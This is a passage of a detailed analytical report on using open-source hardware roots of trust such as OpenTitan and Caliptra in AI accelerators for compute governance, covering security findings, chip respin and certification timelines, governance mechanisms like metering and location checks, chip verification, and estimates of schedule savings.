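These findings show that the projects' validation was incomplete. Caliptra's developers fixed 34 security-relevant bugs in about seven months after a tagged release, and one inexpensive scan found five new ones in OpenTitan's heavily tested RTL. But the findings don't show that these designs have more bugs than proprietary ones, because nobody seems to have published a comparable search of a proprietary root of trust.

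Of these discoveries, only the outside work on Adams Bridge clearly depended on public RTL. The SYNFI and MJOLNIR teams included people from the projects, who would have had the code anyway. Microsoft could have shown NCC Group its code under a confidentiality agreement, as makers of proprietary chips do. Openness made a bigger difference after the flaws were found. An integrator can read the reports, see the fixes and check whether its own version includes them, while the buyer of a proprietary block may never learn that a flaw existed.

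Caliptra's firmware has also been openly audited more than its hardware, and some versions more than others. NCC Group reviewed firmware version 0.9, before the project added the second processor, most of the subsystem and Adams Bridge. Kelly mentions further reviews under OCP SAFE but gives no details. An integrator needs to know which version the reviewers saw, what was in scope and what the developers have changed since.

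### Which findings came early enough

For a chip schedule, the date of a finding matters as much as its severity:

| Finding | Reported | State of the hardware | Chips that could benefit from a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan's AES block vulnerable to faults | 2022 | Before the first tape-out | All |
| Flaw in Caliptra's firmware check | By October 2023 | Before version 1.0 | All that use the final 1.0 code or later |
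| Power-analysis attack on Adams Bridge | January 2025 | Before version 2.0 | Future ones, once the designers mask the step |
| Ten or more bugs in Caliptra's boot ROM code | April to October 2026 | After the release of version 2.1 | Those not yet taped out |
| Doubts about Adams Bridge's partial masking | 2026 | After the release of version 2.1 | Future ones, if the designers add masking |
| Five bugs in Earl Grey's RTL | November 2026 | First chip on sale, second in development | Earl Grey 2 |

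The two earliest findings were a hardware weakness and a ROM flaw, which the projects fixed before anyone had manufactured the final design. Both findings came from planned reviews, which suggests that an integrator should schedule time for its own review before tape-out.

The findings from 2026 are harder to deal with. If the first chips with Caliptra 2.0 launch in 2027, as AMD's pace suggests, they have probably already taped out or soon will. They will contain the 2026 ROM fixes only if their makers kept updating the code until late in the project, and each late update means repeating some tests. Some may also go on sale before the Adams Bridge dispute is settled.

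An AI-chip company starting now could begin with code that includes all the published fixes. It would still have to follow new findings until tape-out and decide each time whether a bug is serious enough to delay the chip. If a serious flaw in the RTL or boot ROM were found after tape-out, the company would have to choose between a respin and selling chips with a known weakness.

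## What industry surveys and certification records say about chip delays

Most chips need at least one respin, so an AI-chip company should plan for one even if its root of trust has no faults. In a survey published in September 2026 by Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, only 5% of respondents working on custom chips said their first silicon was good enough for production. Siemens runs the survey with Wilson Research Group and has kept the same core questions since 2007, so it provides a base rate that can't be drawn from two projects like OpenTitan and Caliptra.

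### How often chips are late

According to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), 604 people took part. Of these, 320 worked on custom chips and the rest on FPGAs. The results for custom chips have become worse over the last four editions:

| Edition | Worked at first silicon | Behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | 68% |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | Most |

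The older figures come from Foster's *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* (2020), Siemens' *Part 12* (2023) and Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*.

Design verification took an average of 49% of project time in 2026. SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure, up to 70%, partly because it measures effort rather than time. A project can spend half its months on verification but have far more engineers working in those months.

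Errors in the chip's logic are still a major cause of respins, according to Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), but respondents also reported problems with firmware, security, safety, power and clocks. Harry Foster, who wrote the study, doesn't think any single cause explains the decline.

In the 2020 edition, flaws in security features contributed to 10% of respins, and problems with tuning analog circuits contributed to 41%. A ready-made root of trust could reduce the security flaws, but it does little about the analog problems because the integrator supplies the analog parts. Security has probably become a more common cause of respins since 2020. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that security errors were rising as a cause in 2024. By then, 83% of custom-chip projects included security features, up from 54% in 2020,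 according to Sigasi's *Verification is eating the schedule*.

Changes to the specification also cause many respins. An executive at the design-software company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that the 2024 survey linked 70% of respins to design errors that came from such changes. If a regulator revised its requirements for a governance feature halfway through a chip project, a respin would become more likely.

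The survey has little on reused blocks. Foster wrote in 2020 that projects that spend very little time on verification typically combine blocks someone has already verified, while projects with a lot of new design spend the most. This supports the case for reuse, but projects that mostly combine old blocks may also be simpler in other ways. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) warns that correct blocks can still fail together because of how hardware, firmware and power management interact.

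In Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Foster says companies new to chip design have more trouble than others. Foster names carmakers, consumer brands and large cloud companies, and says many of them underestimate verification at the start, but gives no separate success rate for them.

### What the survey can't show

The 5% figure understates how many chip projects went well, because it counts every chip that needed a second version as a failure, even if its makers had planned one. Earl Grey would be one of these, although OpenTitan's partners always meant to manufacture it twice. The Synopsys executive said that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. The "behind schedule" figure has a similar weakness, because it depends on how optimistic the original schedule was.

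The trend is also less certain than the table suggests. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) says that a sample provider has recruited the participants since 2024, whereas earlier participants came from industry mailing lists. Some of the drop from 24% to 14% may therefore reflect a change in who responded. Siemens's accounts of the recruitment conflict, however, because its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes list-based recruitment for the 2024 edition.

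The drop from 14% to 5% is harder to dismiss because Siemens used the same recruitment method for both editions. Five percent of the 320 participants is 16 people. The sample isn't random, but if it were, the margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points, much less than the size of the drop. The sample has a high share of people who work on processors and AI accelerators, which makes it more relevant to AI chips but less representative of the industry. Participants also report on their own projects, and nobody checks their answers. Siemens also has an interest in the result because it sells tools for finding bugs before manufacture.

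AI tools may soon make these figures outdated. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants said they used AI in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9% described it as broadly integrated into their work. Many of the chips in the survey were probably designed before these tools were good.

### How long designs, respins and wiring changes take

The survey counts respins but doesn't say how long each one takes. For that, the evidence comes from individual chips.

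Chipmakers seldom announce when they start a design, so few accelerators have a documented time from start to shipment. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit is an exception. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google designed, verified, built and deployed it in 15 months. This is close to a best case, because the chip could only run trained models, used an older manufacturing process, and went into Google's own servers, so it did not have to be prepared for outside customers. A modern accelerator, made of several pieces of silicon and stacks of fast memory, should take considerably longer.

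The best-documented full respin is Earl Grey's, which took about eight months from the code freeze for its second version to the arrival of production chips. An accelerator respin could take longer, because the layout is much larger and the more advanced process has more manufacturing steps. But it could be quicker if engineers need to correct only one fault, since they can leave most of the layout alone, whereas Earl Grey's second version had many changes. Foster writes that a single respin at an advanced node can set a company back an entire product cycle.

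Some faults can be fixed without a full respin. A factory builds a chip's transistors first, then adds layers of metal wiring on top. If engineers can fix a fault by rewiring existing transistors, they need new masks only for some of the metal layers. Designers often scatter unused logic gates across a chip for this purpose. The factory can also set aside wafers with finished transistors and no wiring, so that corrected chips skip the first part of manufacturing. Some types of ROM store their contents in the wiring layers, so engineers may also be able to fix a boot ROM bug by changing only those layers.

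Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators give an idea of the delay. In May 2024, Nvidia told investors that production shipments would start that quarter and ramp up in the next. In August, it reported that it had changed a mask to improve the yield, and it moved the ramp back by one quarter. Its chief executive said the chip's functions had not changed. SemiAnalysis reported rumors at the time that the change affected the upper metal layers. A smaller company might have to wait longer for the factory, because Nvidia is one of the chip industry's most important customers.

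### How long certification takes

Some customers also require an independent certificate. Cryptographic products must meet the FIPS 140-3 standard for use by the US government. An accredited laboratory tests the product and sends a report to a validation program run by the US standards institute NIST and Canada's cybersecurity agency. The program reviews the report, sends questions back to the laboratory and issues a certificate.

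For years, most of the waiting happened before the review began. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* notes that only 19 products had received FIPS 140-3 certificates by February 2024, although the program had been accepting submissions since 2022. In autumn 2025, Lawlor (2025) counted 236 products in process and estimated that the program had about 15 people to handle them. The program then aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by mid-2026.

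sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, part of a project that archives certification records, has the history of a security engine for Amazon's servers. sec-certs also followed a module for an Intel network chip. These two can be compared with a software product from the company SafeLogic, which entered the queue a year later:

| Product | Entered the queue | Wait before review | Review to final stage | Total |
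|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's server security engine | By May 24, 2025 | 329 days | 48 days | 377 days |
| Intel's network chip module | By June 7, 2025 | 250 days | 91 days | 341 days |
| SafeLogic's software | May 19, 2026 | Unknown | Unfinished | More than 195 days |

SafeLogic's submission date comes from Archer's *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (2026). NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) shows that reviewers' comments on the product were still being answered on November 30, 2026.

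The queue before review had mostly disappeared by then. Of the 13 products waiting for review on NIST's list, nine had been waiting less than five weeks. The other four, all SK hynix drives, had been waiting since 2025. The program had therefore come close to its target, but the review itself still takes time. One security device had been in review since July 30.

The government's part of certification might take six months to a year for a chip submitted now. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two chips in the old queue and one software product in the new one. It excludes the laboratory's testing and the company's own preparation. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* puts the whole process at 18 to 30 months and more than $200,000. Its time estimate is probably too long now because it assumes a wait of almost two years before review.

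Certification doesn't have to delay a launch unless a customer or a law requires the certificate first. AMD began selling its "Granite Ridge" desktop processors in August 2024. *Cryptographic Testing*, a list of certificates published by the laboratory atsec, shows that the processors' security coprocessor received its FIPS certificate 27 months later, on November 13, 2026. AMD may have submitted the coprocessor late, so the 27 months don't measure how long certification took.

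Under Common Criteria, an international standard, the maker writes down what the product protects and against whom, and a laboratory checks the claims. For security chips, the laboratory usually attacks the hardware as part of this check. How long certification takes depends heavily on how demanding the claims are, and there is less public evidence on it than for FIPS. Production versions of OpenTitan's Earl Grey existed by February 2025, and 19 months later Antmicro still described Common Criteria certification as a target. Nuvoton and Google don't seem to have said when the evaluation started, so the actual wait could be much shorter than 19 months.

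### Which OpenTitan and Caliptra chips have certificates

There is no public evidence that any chip containing OpenTitan or Caliptra had been certified on the basis of either design by late November 2026. None of the 172 products that NIST named on November 30 has Caliptra or OpenTitan in its name, and none comes from Nuvoton, Axiado or ASPEED.

This doesn't rule out a certificate or a pending application. NIST withholds the names of nine more products, products still at a laboratory are on a different list, and issued certificates are in a separate database. A product's name also may not show what it contains. For example, Google has an entry called "River Cryptographic Module", and Samsung has two for a "Cryptographic Sub-Chip Evan".

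lowRISC offers engineering help with FIPS and Common Criteria certification for OpenTitan designs, which suggests that users still have to obtain their own certificates. At the October 2026 OCP summit, two Samsung engineers were due to explain where L.O.C.K., Caliptra's system for drive keys, differs from what FIPS reviewers expect. The CHIPS Alliance program refers to "ongoing compliance efforts". It also describes a proposed design for future chips in which Caliptra would be the only FIPS-certified source of keys in a chip.

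### Why "FIPS ready" code doesn't certify a chip

CHIPS Alliance calls Caliptra "FIPS 140-3 Ready" and says it can pass the validation program, meaning that the developers designed it to meet the standard. A certificate, however, applies to a particular product with a defined boundary and exact hardware and firmware versions. Caliptra's source code has no fuses, memories or noise source until an integrator adds them, so the code alone can't show that the finished product meets the standard.

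The noise source is the clearest example of the difference. The validation process, as Lawlor outlines it, includes a description of the noise source and samples from it. The samples have to come from the chip's own noise source, and if they are too predictable, the integrator may have to change settings or even circuits, however good the Caliptra code is.

AMD's certificates are also tied to particular products. AMD uses a cryptographic coprocessor in many processors, but the two certificates from November 2026 cover "Phoenix2" and "Granite Ridge" separately. In April, according to atsec, AMD received one certificate for "Strix Halo" and another for both "Strix 1" and "Krackan 1". A company can therefore sometimes put related chips on one certificate, but it can't count on a single certificate to cover every chip with the same kind of block.

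An integrator can still reuse a lot of evidence if it doesn't modify the code. The design documents, the source code review and the setup for testing cryptographic algorithms should carry over, though a laboratory will generally want test results from the implementation in the new chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Navigating FIPS 140-3* describes how suppliers write such documents once for a reusable block and maintain them across generations. It adds that using a block with its own certificate still leaves some certification work for the product.

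Some proprietary suppliers go further than Caliptra's developers. Rambus, for example, obtained a FIPS 140-3 certificate for its RT-660 root of trust and says this significantly shortens its customers' time to market. Rambus has an interest in saying so because it sells the block, and it doesn't say how many months customers save. Still, a reviewer who has already approved a similar design may well have fewer questions.

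OpenTitan's best certification material is available only to paying members. They receive private documents from the first OpenTitan chips, including Common Criteria documentation, according to lowRISC's *Adopting best-in-class secure hardware becomes easier, faster and more affordable*. A company that only downloads the code would have to write its own. Members also benefit from the project's work with Fraunhofer AISEC, whose hardware laboratory is certified for Common Criteria work, according to lowRISC's *Fraunhofer AISEC joins OpenTitan coalition as an official security testing partner*.

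Late fixes complicate certification. If an integrator adopts a late fix to Caliptra's boot ROM, the laboratory has to decide which tests to repeat. If the integrator leaves the fix out to keep the version the laboratory has tested, it may get a certificate for a chip with a known bug.

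## What governance proposals need from a chip, and how long they say it would take

Published estimates of how long it would take to put governance features into AI chips range from 18 months to about eight years. The 18 months covers development, and the eight years runs until chips with the features have largely replaced those without. Most of the proposals behind these estimates need parts that OpenTitan and Caliptra lack, such as usage meters and tamper-evident enclosures.

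### What a root of trust covers

The most ambitious proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, described in three reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that sees all the data entering and leaving the chip. This processor could certify that a company trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules, for example by blocking a chip whose license has expired. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect the design to be most useful between states, which have no third party they all trust.

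Other proposals are for single features. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends working on licensing and on limits on links between chips in parallel with FlexHEGs, which are still a concept. The table compares these features with what OpenTitan and Caliptra offer.

| Feature | Does a root of trust provide it? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes | Provisioning at the factory |
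| Firmware checks | Yes | Signing keys that the parties accept |
| Rollback protection | Yes | Someone to raise the minimum version after a fix |
| Attestation | Yes | A verifier with a list of acceptable firmware |
| Usage metering | No | Protected counters, and a way to add up counts across chips |
| Limits on chip-to-chip links | No | Control over the networking hardware |
| Location checks | In part: it can sign the reply | Trusted servers at known places, and fast replies |
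| Offline licensing | In part: it can check the license | A trustworthy clock, and a circuit that stops the chip |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | No | Seals or sensors, and inspections |

Rollback protection stops an owner from reinstalling old firmware that has a valid signature but a known flaw. The chip stores a minimum version number and rejects any older firmware.

*Usage metering.* Some of the hardware for metering already exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a RAND analysis that found counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, link traffic and power in Nvidia's H100 accelerators. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Attestation could show which firmware was reading the counters, but it couldn't rule out tampering with the circuits.

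Large training runs also use thousands of chips, and adding up their counts is harder than it looks. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, the first would add the second's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, when the two had done 3,000 between them. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each guarantee processor keep a separate count cᵢ for every chip i that contributed to its data, and send the whole list along with any data it passes on. The receiver then updates each entry:

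cᵢ = the larger of its own cᵢ and the received cᵢ

The total is the sum of the entries, so no operation counts twice. For a million chips, the list takes up about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the data accelerators normally exchange. The scheme works only if the guarantee processor handles all the traffic, but a root of trust normally sits outside the main data path.

*Offline licensing* uses signed messages, called licenses, that each let a chip run for a limited time, such as three months. The chip doesn't need an internet connection to receive one. A root of trust can check a license's signature much as it checks firmware. The chip also needs a clock that the owner can't turn back and a way to stop its main processor. Petrie and Aarne would put a minimum firmware version in each license, so that an owner who refused an update would eventually be unable to use the chip. They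 would also require several parties to sign any change to the rules, so that no single state could impose excessive restrictions.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into a chip, each of which checks for a valid license and otherwise stops some essential function. If there were only one, an attacker would need to defeat only that block. In the paper's example, 10,000 blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The weakness is that the blocks are spread over the whole chip, with no single protective boundary around them.

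*Location checks.* A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light,

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers. Each millisecond the chip spends preparing its reply adds 150 kilometers to the possible distance, so slow firmware makes the check less precise. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer unless someone has extracted the chip's key and installed it in a machine near the server. A root of trust is useful here mainly because it protects that key.

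*Limits on links.* One idea is to sell chips in fixed sets, with each chip able to exchange data at full speed only with others in its set. This would make it harder to build a large cluster from diverted chips. Certificates from a root of trust could identify the members of a set, but the networking hardware would have to enforce the limit.

*Enclosures.* Physical protection is what existing designs offer least. Caliptra's threat model excludes any attack that requires removing the lid of the chip's package. For AI chips, Petrie and Aarne consider seals and cameras like those used for nuclear materials, and enclosure walls containing a conductive mesh. The mesh's electrical properties generate a secret key, so cutting the mesh destroys the key. Companies already sell sealed boxes for small cryptographic processors, but as of April 2025 only four devices with the highest US government rating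 were on sale, and nobody outside their makers knew how well they would resist a state. An AI accelerator also gives off far more heat than these processors, and its enclosure has to let that heat out.

Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to have many features that Earl Grey has, including secure boot, public-key cryptography, a random number generator, a second processor to check the first, and protection against voltage disturbances. But they would also like the guarantee processor to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 main processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, encrypt at least 800 gigabits per second, and read the accelerator's memory directly. These tasks need a much bigger circuit than a root of trust.

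### How long the proposals say it would take

Later authors often start from the estimate in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS proposes putting a hardened security module on every high-performance AI chip to block the chip from working unless its firmware and license are up to date. It estimates that leading chip firms could develop adequate versions with 18 months to four years of technical effort. It considers the missing functions moderate extensions of what AI chips already have, and expects the main difficulty to be making chips tamper-evident or tamper-proof. A ready-made root of trust would therefore help least with that difficulty.

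CNAS thinks deployment could begin before the final version is ready. Chipmakers could first add an early form of licensing to exported chips through a firmware update, then make later chips tamper-evident, and only then try to make them tamper-proof.

Petrie and Aarne look beyond development to the time when the new chips have displaced the old ones. For features built into the accelerator, they add two intervals:

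- 1 to 4 years to change all the leading accelerator designs
- 2.7 to 3.9 years after launch until the older chips are no longer useful for frontier AI development

The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, starting when the manufacturers begin active work. Petrie and Aarne call the first interval a rough estimate. Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, but some of Petrie and Aarne's sources say that major changes take three years from design to rollout. The second interval rests on better evidence. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, the total computing power of Nvidia chips in use was growing about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, if every chip sold after a certain date had the features, older chips would provide about a tenth of the total computing power after 2.7 years and a twenty-fifth after 3.9. Slower growth would lengthen the wait.

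Retrofitting could be faster. Petrie and Aarne outline a program costing $10 million to $100 million in which an outside group would develop a tamper-evident enclosure, a guarantee processor in the network card, and software that checks workloads against rules. They expect deployment within two to four years if the parts prove easy to integrate. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for accelerator designers to build the features in.

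They also estimate the effort for each part. An open-source guarantee processor block would take 10 to 40 person-years, and the team could begin by surveying existing designs "such as OpenTitan". The estimates for the whole program total about 42 person-years at the low end and at least 92 at the high end, with workload-checking software making up much of the effort outside the processor. The processor estimate looks low for a design from scratch, since OpenTitan had at least 140 contributors by its RTL freeze, though many may have worked on it only part-time. The estimate is more plausible for a team that reuses an existing block.

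Ansari reviewed the literature and rated 20 governance mechanisms by how close they are to use. Ansari rated on-chip metering "requires R&D", the second-lowest of four grades, meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari repeats CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years and adds four years for widespread deployment, a figure also credited to CNAS, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Ansari warns that the advanced chip industry may stay concentrated in a few countries for about the same length of time, and this concentration makes such rules practical to impose.

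*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the research that verification still needs, based on 18 expert interviews. The list includes developing highly vetted, open-source designs for secure boot and tamper-proofing, and getting them into leading AI chips. OpenTitan and Caliptra partly meet the first need but have made little visible progress on the second, since no maker has confirmed using Caliptra in an AI accelerator.

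| Source | Estimate | Basis | OpenTitan or Caliptra? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024 | 18 months to 4 years of development | Its own judgment | Its summary names neither |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | 3.7 to 7.9 years until built-in features displace older chips | Rough estimate, plus data on chips in use | OpenTitan as a possible basis, Caliptra in a reference |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | 2 to 4 years for a retrofit, if integration is easy | Their own judgment | As above |
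| Baker and colleagues, July 2025 | A list of research problems | Literature and interviews | Caliptra, in a reference |
| Ansari, April 2026 | 5.5 to 8 years including deployment | CNAS's figures | Both |

Ansari writes that the FlexHEG researchers recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra for the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne use weaker wording, mentioning OpenTitan as one possible foundation and citing Caliptra only as an open-source alternative.

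The agreement between these ranges is weak evidence because they are not independent. Onni Aarne was an author of both the CNAS and the FlexHEG estimates, and Ansari repeats the CNAS estimate. None of the ranges appears to be based on how long a finished root of trust took to develop. The low end of eighteen months looks optimistic for features that need new circuits, since AMD's first processors with Caliptra came 22 to 29 months after the code, even without governance features. It is more believable for features that need only new firmware.

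The blog post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* suggests cutting CNAS's estimate for the most secure versions by about a year because start-ups have begun working on tamper protection, but it says the right adjustment is very unclear. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the lead time to large-scale use as an open question.

### What AI chips can already do

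AI chips already contain security hardware that their makers designed themselves. CNAS found in 2024 that chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia had many of the functions governance would need. According to Petrie and Aarne, each Nvidia accelerator has 10 to 40 small control processors. Some of them make up the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the host and can reach everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. That would make it a convenient place for governance firmware, but the design is proprietary, so outsiders would find it hard to confirm what the firmware does.

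Nvidia's accelerators also support attestation as part of confidential computing. According to Petrie and Aarne, this was still an early-access feature in April 2025 that worked within a single server, and Nvidia did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Nvidia had suggested that the next generation would support work across several accelerators. Google and Huawei have also built or announced versions of confidential computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used existing versions in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

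EQTY Lab and Mithril Security use such features to document how a model was made. In EQTY's system, keys inside the processor and the accelerator sign a record of the software that the machine loaded, and an auditor compares this record with detailed logs. The record is hard to fake, but the owner can still do a second training run with the recording software switched off. Existing chips are therefore better at proving what an owner chose to disclose than at enforcing a limit.

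Location checks are closest to practical use. In December 2025 Nvidia described optional monitoring software that can give the approximate location of a customer's accelerators. It uses the chips' attestation functions and the time messages take to reach Nvidia's servers. Because installation is voluntary, the software helps honest owners keep track of their chips more than it helps governments find smuggled ones.

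The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips and give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement. Later versions may set a different deadline. No company could design and manufacture a new root of trust in 180 days, so chipmakers would have to use what their chips already have, which may be enough for a basic check. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal, argues that chipmakers can introduce delay-based location checks quickly with existing functions, but that secure versions of other mechanisms may take years of research. It therefore recommends staggered deadlines.

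The makers' own roots of trust may not be secure enough. Experts interviewed by Baker and colleagues often favored a region of the chip dedicated entirely to security, but Nvidia's GPU System Processor also handles other tasks. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. If a hardware flaw could not be patched, replacing four million H100 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Since most chips already have some root of trust, the strongest argument for using OpenTitan or Caliptra in an AI chip may therefore be that outsiders can examine them.

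### Whether the chip matches the published design

Outsiders can examine the code, but a state that distrusts the chip's maker also has to know whether the factory built what the code describes. Baker and colleagues consider the hardest case, in which the designer, the manufacturer, the cloud company and the user all help their government deceive an inspector. The chip might then contain a genuine copy of an open root of trust as a decoy, while a different circuit controls the chip.

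Someone could add a backdoor at any step between the published RTL and the finished silicon. The integrator also supplies the fuses, the memories and the noise source, so these parts have no public design to compare the chip with.

Attestation doesn't rule out altered hardware, because an altered chip could still sign a correct report about its firmware. Nothing checks the boot ROM, and a malicious one could hide its own changes, so the inspector would have to read its contents directly from the silicon.

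Baker and colleagues suggest imaging a random sample of chips. A laboratory removes a chip's layers one at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope and compares the pictures with the layout that the maker has disclosed. Engineers then reconstruct the circuit from the layout and check it against the source code. The chip industry already uses these methods to investigate failures and patent disputes, but no one has automated them for this purpose, and Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned layout against source code as an open problem. Inspectors could instead rerun the software that produced the layout, but the software can give different results each time, and running it for a modern design may require 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

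Advanced chips can have up to 100 layers. To save time, a laboratory could image each layer on a separate chip, or image only the root of trust and its surroundings. Imaging only that area is much cheaper, but it could miss a circuit elsewhere on the chip that bypasses the root of trust.

The size of the sample depends on how the cheater works. A backdoor in the masks is in every chip printed from them, so a few samples are enough if the imaging is good. A cheater who could afford a second set of masks might alter only some of the chips. If a fraction f of the chips is altered and the inspector picks n at random from a large stock,

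chance of missing them all = (1 − f)ⁿ

A sample of 300 chips would miss every altered chip about 5% of the time if 1% of the chips were altered, and 74% of the time if 0.1% were. Imaging destroys the chips, so at $30,000 each, a sample of 300 would cost $9 million before any laboratory work. Sampling might be acceptable under a treaty that covers thousands of chips working together, because a cheater would need many altered chips to gain much, but it would be a poor way to find a handful of them.

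According to Petrie and Aarne, building the guarantee processor into the same piece of silicon as the accelerator would make some substitutions harder, because one set of masks would print both. This helps only if someone has verified the masks or the chips made from them.

Trusted manufacture would reduce the need for imaging. The US Department of Defense has a program for approving foundries, but a foundry that the US trusts is unlikely to satisfy China, and vice versa. Both sides could instead send inspectors to watch production. An interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that a change to an existing chip's masks normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail, so many employees would know about it. Whistleblowers and interviews with staff could back up the technical checks, though a government running a secret program could restrict it to a small,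 carefully chosen group.

Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to depend less on any one factory. The parties could install three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, run the same calculation on all three, and accept the answer that at least two give. However, a single compromised processor might still be able to sabotage the accelerator. Alternatively, the parties could run the checks on an FPGA, whose regular structure is easier to inspect and whose circuits they can rearrange after manufacture, so a backdoor designer wouldn't know which parts to target. But an FPGA is a separate component that the owner could try to disconnect.

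Even a perfect match between chip and code shows only that the factory followed the design. If the designer is not trusted either, someone has to check the design itself for backdoors. Open code makes this possible, but it is still difficult. The best published automated scan of Caliptra's firmware missed half of the known bugs, which were presumably accidental, and a deliberate flaw could be better hidden.

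In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) considered attacks from design through manufacture, concluded that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommended combining several. A treaty might combine an open design, imaging of sample chips, and inspectors at the factory, with seals or cameras to detect tampering after delivery. Each of these takes time to negotiate and set up, and the published estimates for developing the chips don't appear to include that time.

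Baker and colleagues also consider separate devices that watch an AI chip from outside, for example by intercepting its network traffic. The inspecting side could buy the parts from suppliers it trusts and replace them if they had a flaw, without touching the accelerators. A discrete root of trust such as Earl Grey could give such a device its identity and check its firmware. But the inspectors would see less of what the chip was doing, and someone would still have to develop the equipment for analyzing the traffic.

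## How much time a ready-made root of trust could save

Reusing OpenTitan or Caliptra instead of designing a new root of trust could save either about two years or no time at all in getting an AI chip with governance features to the factory. The saving depends mostly on whether the new root of trust would have been the last part of the chip to be ready. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the time saved with either design, so it has to be calculated from the projects' dates and some assumptions.

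### A formula for the saving

Suppose the work before tape-out has these parts, measured in months:

- R: developing a new root of trust
- I: integrating a ready-made one instead
- V: adding the governance logic, which starts when the root of trust is ready
- A: developing the rest of the chip, in parallel with the other work

The chip can go to the factory when both tracks are finished, so the slower one sets the date. That is max(R + V, A) with a new root of trust and max(I + V, A) with a ready-made one:

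saving = max(R + V, A) − max(I + V, A)

| Input | Months | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, slow | 48 | Documented, rounded | OpenTitan took 43 months from announcement to RTL freeze and 51 to validated samples |
| R, fast | 18 | Documented, rounded | Caliptra took 16 months from announcement to version 1.0, plus unknown earlier work |
| I | 9 | Assumed | No integrator has published a figure |
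| V | 12 | Assumed | No chipmaker has published a figure |
| A | 36 | Assumed from a published upper figure | Processor development can take up to three years |

If a new root of trust would take as long as OpenTitan,

saving = max(60, 36) − max(21, 36) = 60 − 36 = 24 months.

If it would take only as long as Caliptra,

saving = max(30, 36) − max(21, 36) = 36 − 36 = 0 months.

In the second example, the governance logic is ready six months before the rest of the chip even without reuse, so finishing it sooner does not bring the launch forward. Reuse may still save the company a lot of labor. If 20 engineers would have spent 18 months on a new root of trust, and five can integrate a ready-made one in nine months, the company saves about 26 engineer-years.

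Saving 24 months would matter a great deal to a governance program. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that the pool of chips without governance features grows as long as the features are delayed. If the total computing power of Nvidia's chips keeps growing 2.3-fold a year, the rate Petrie and Aarne use, launching 24 months later would leave about 5.3 times as much computing power in chips without the features.

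### How much the inputs matter

With V at 12 months and A at 36, the root of trust can take 24 months before it delays anything. Reuse can save each month of R beyond that. For the same reason, the value of I, the least certain input, makes no difference as long as it stays below 24 months.

| Change to the slow example | Without reuse | With reuse | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 36 | 24 |
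| R = 43, OpenTitan's time to RTL freeze | 55 | 36 | 19 |
| I = 23, the whole interval at Rivos | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| V = 24 | 72 | 36 | 36 |
| A = 24 | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| A = 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Governance logic developed in parallel | 48 | 36 | 12 |

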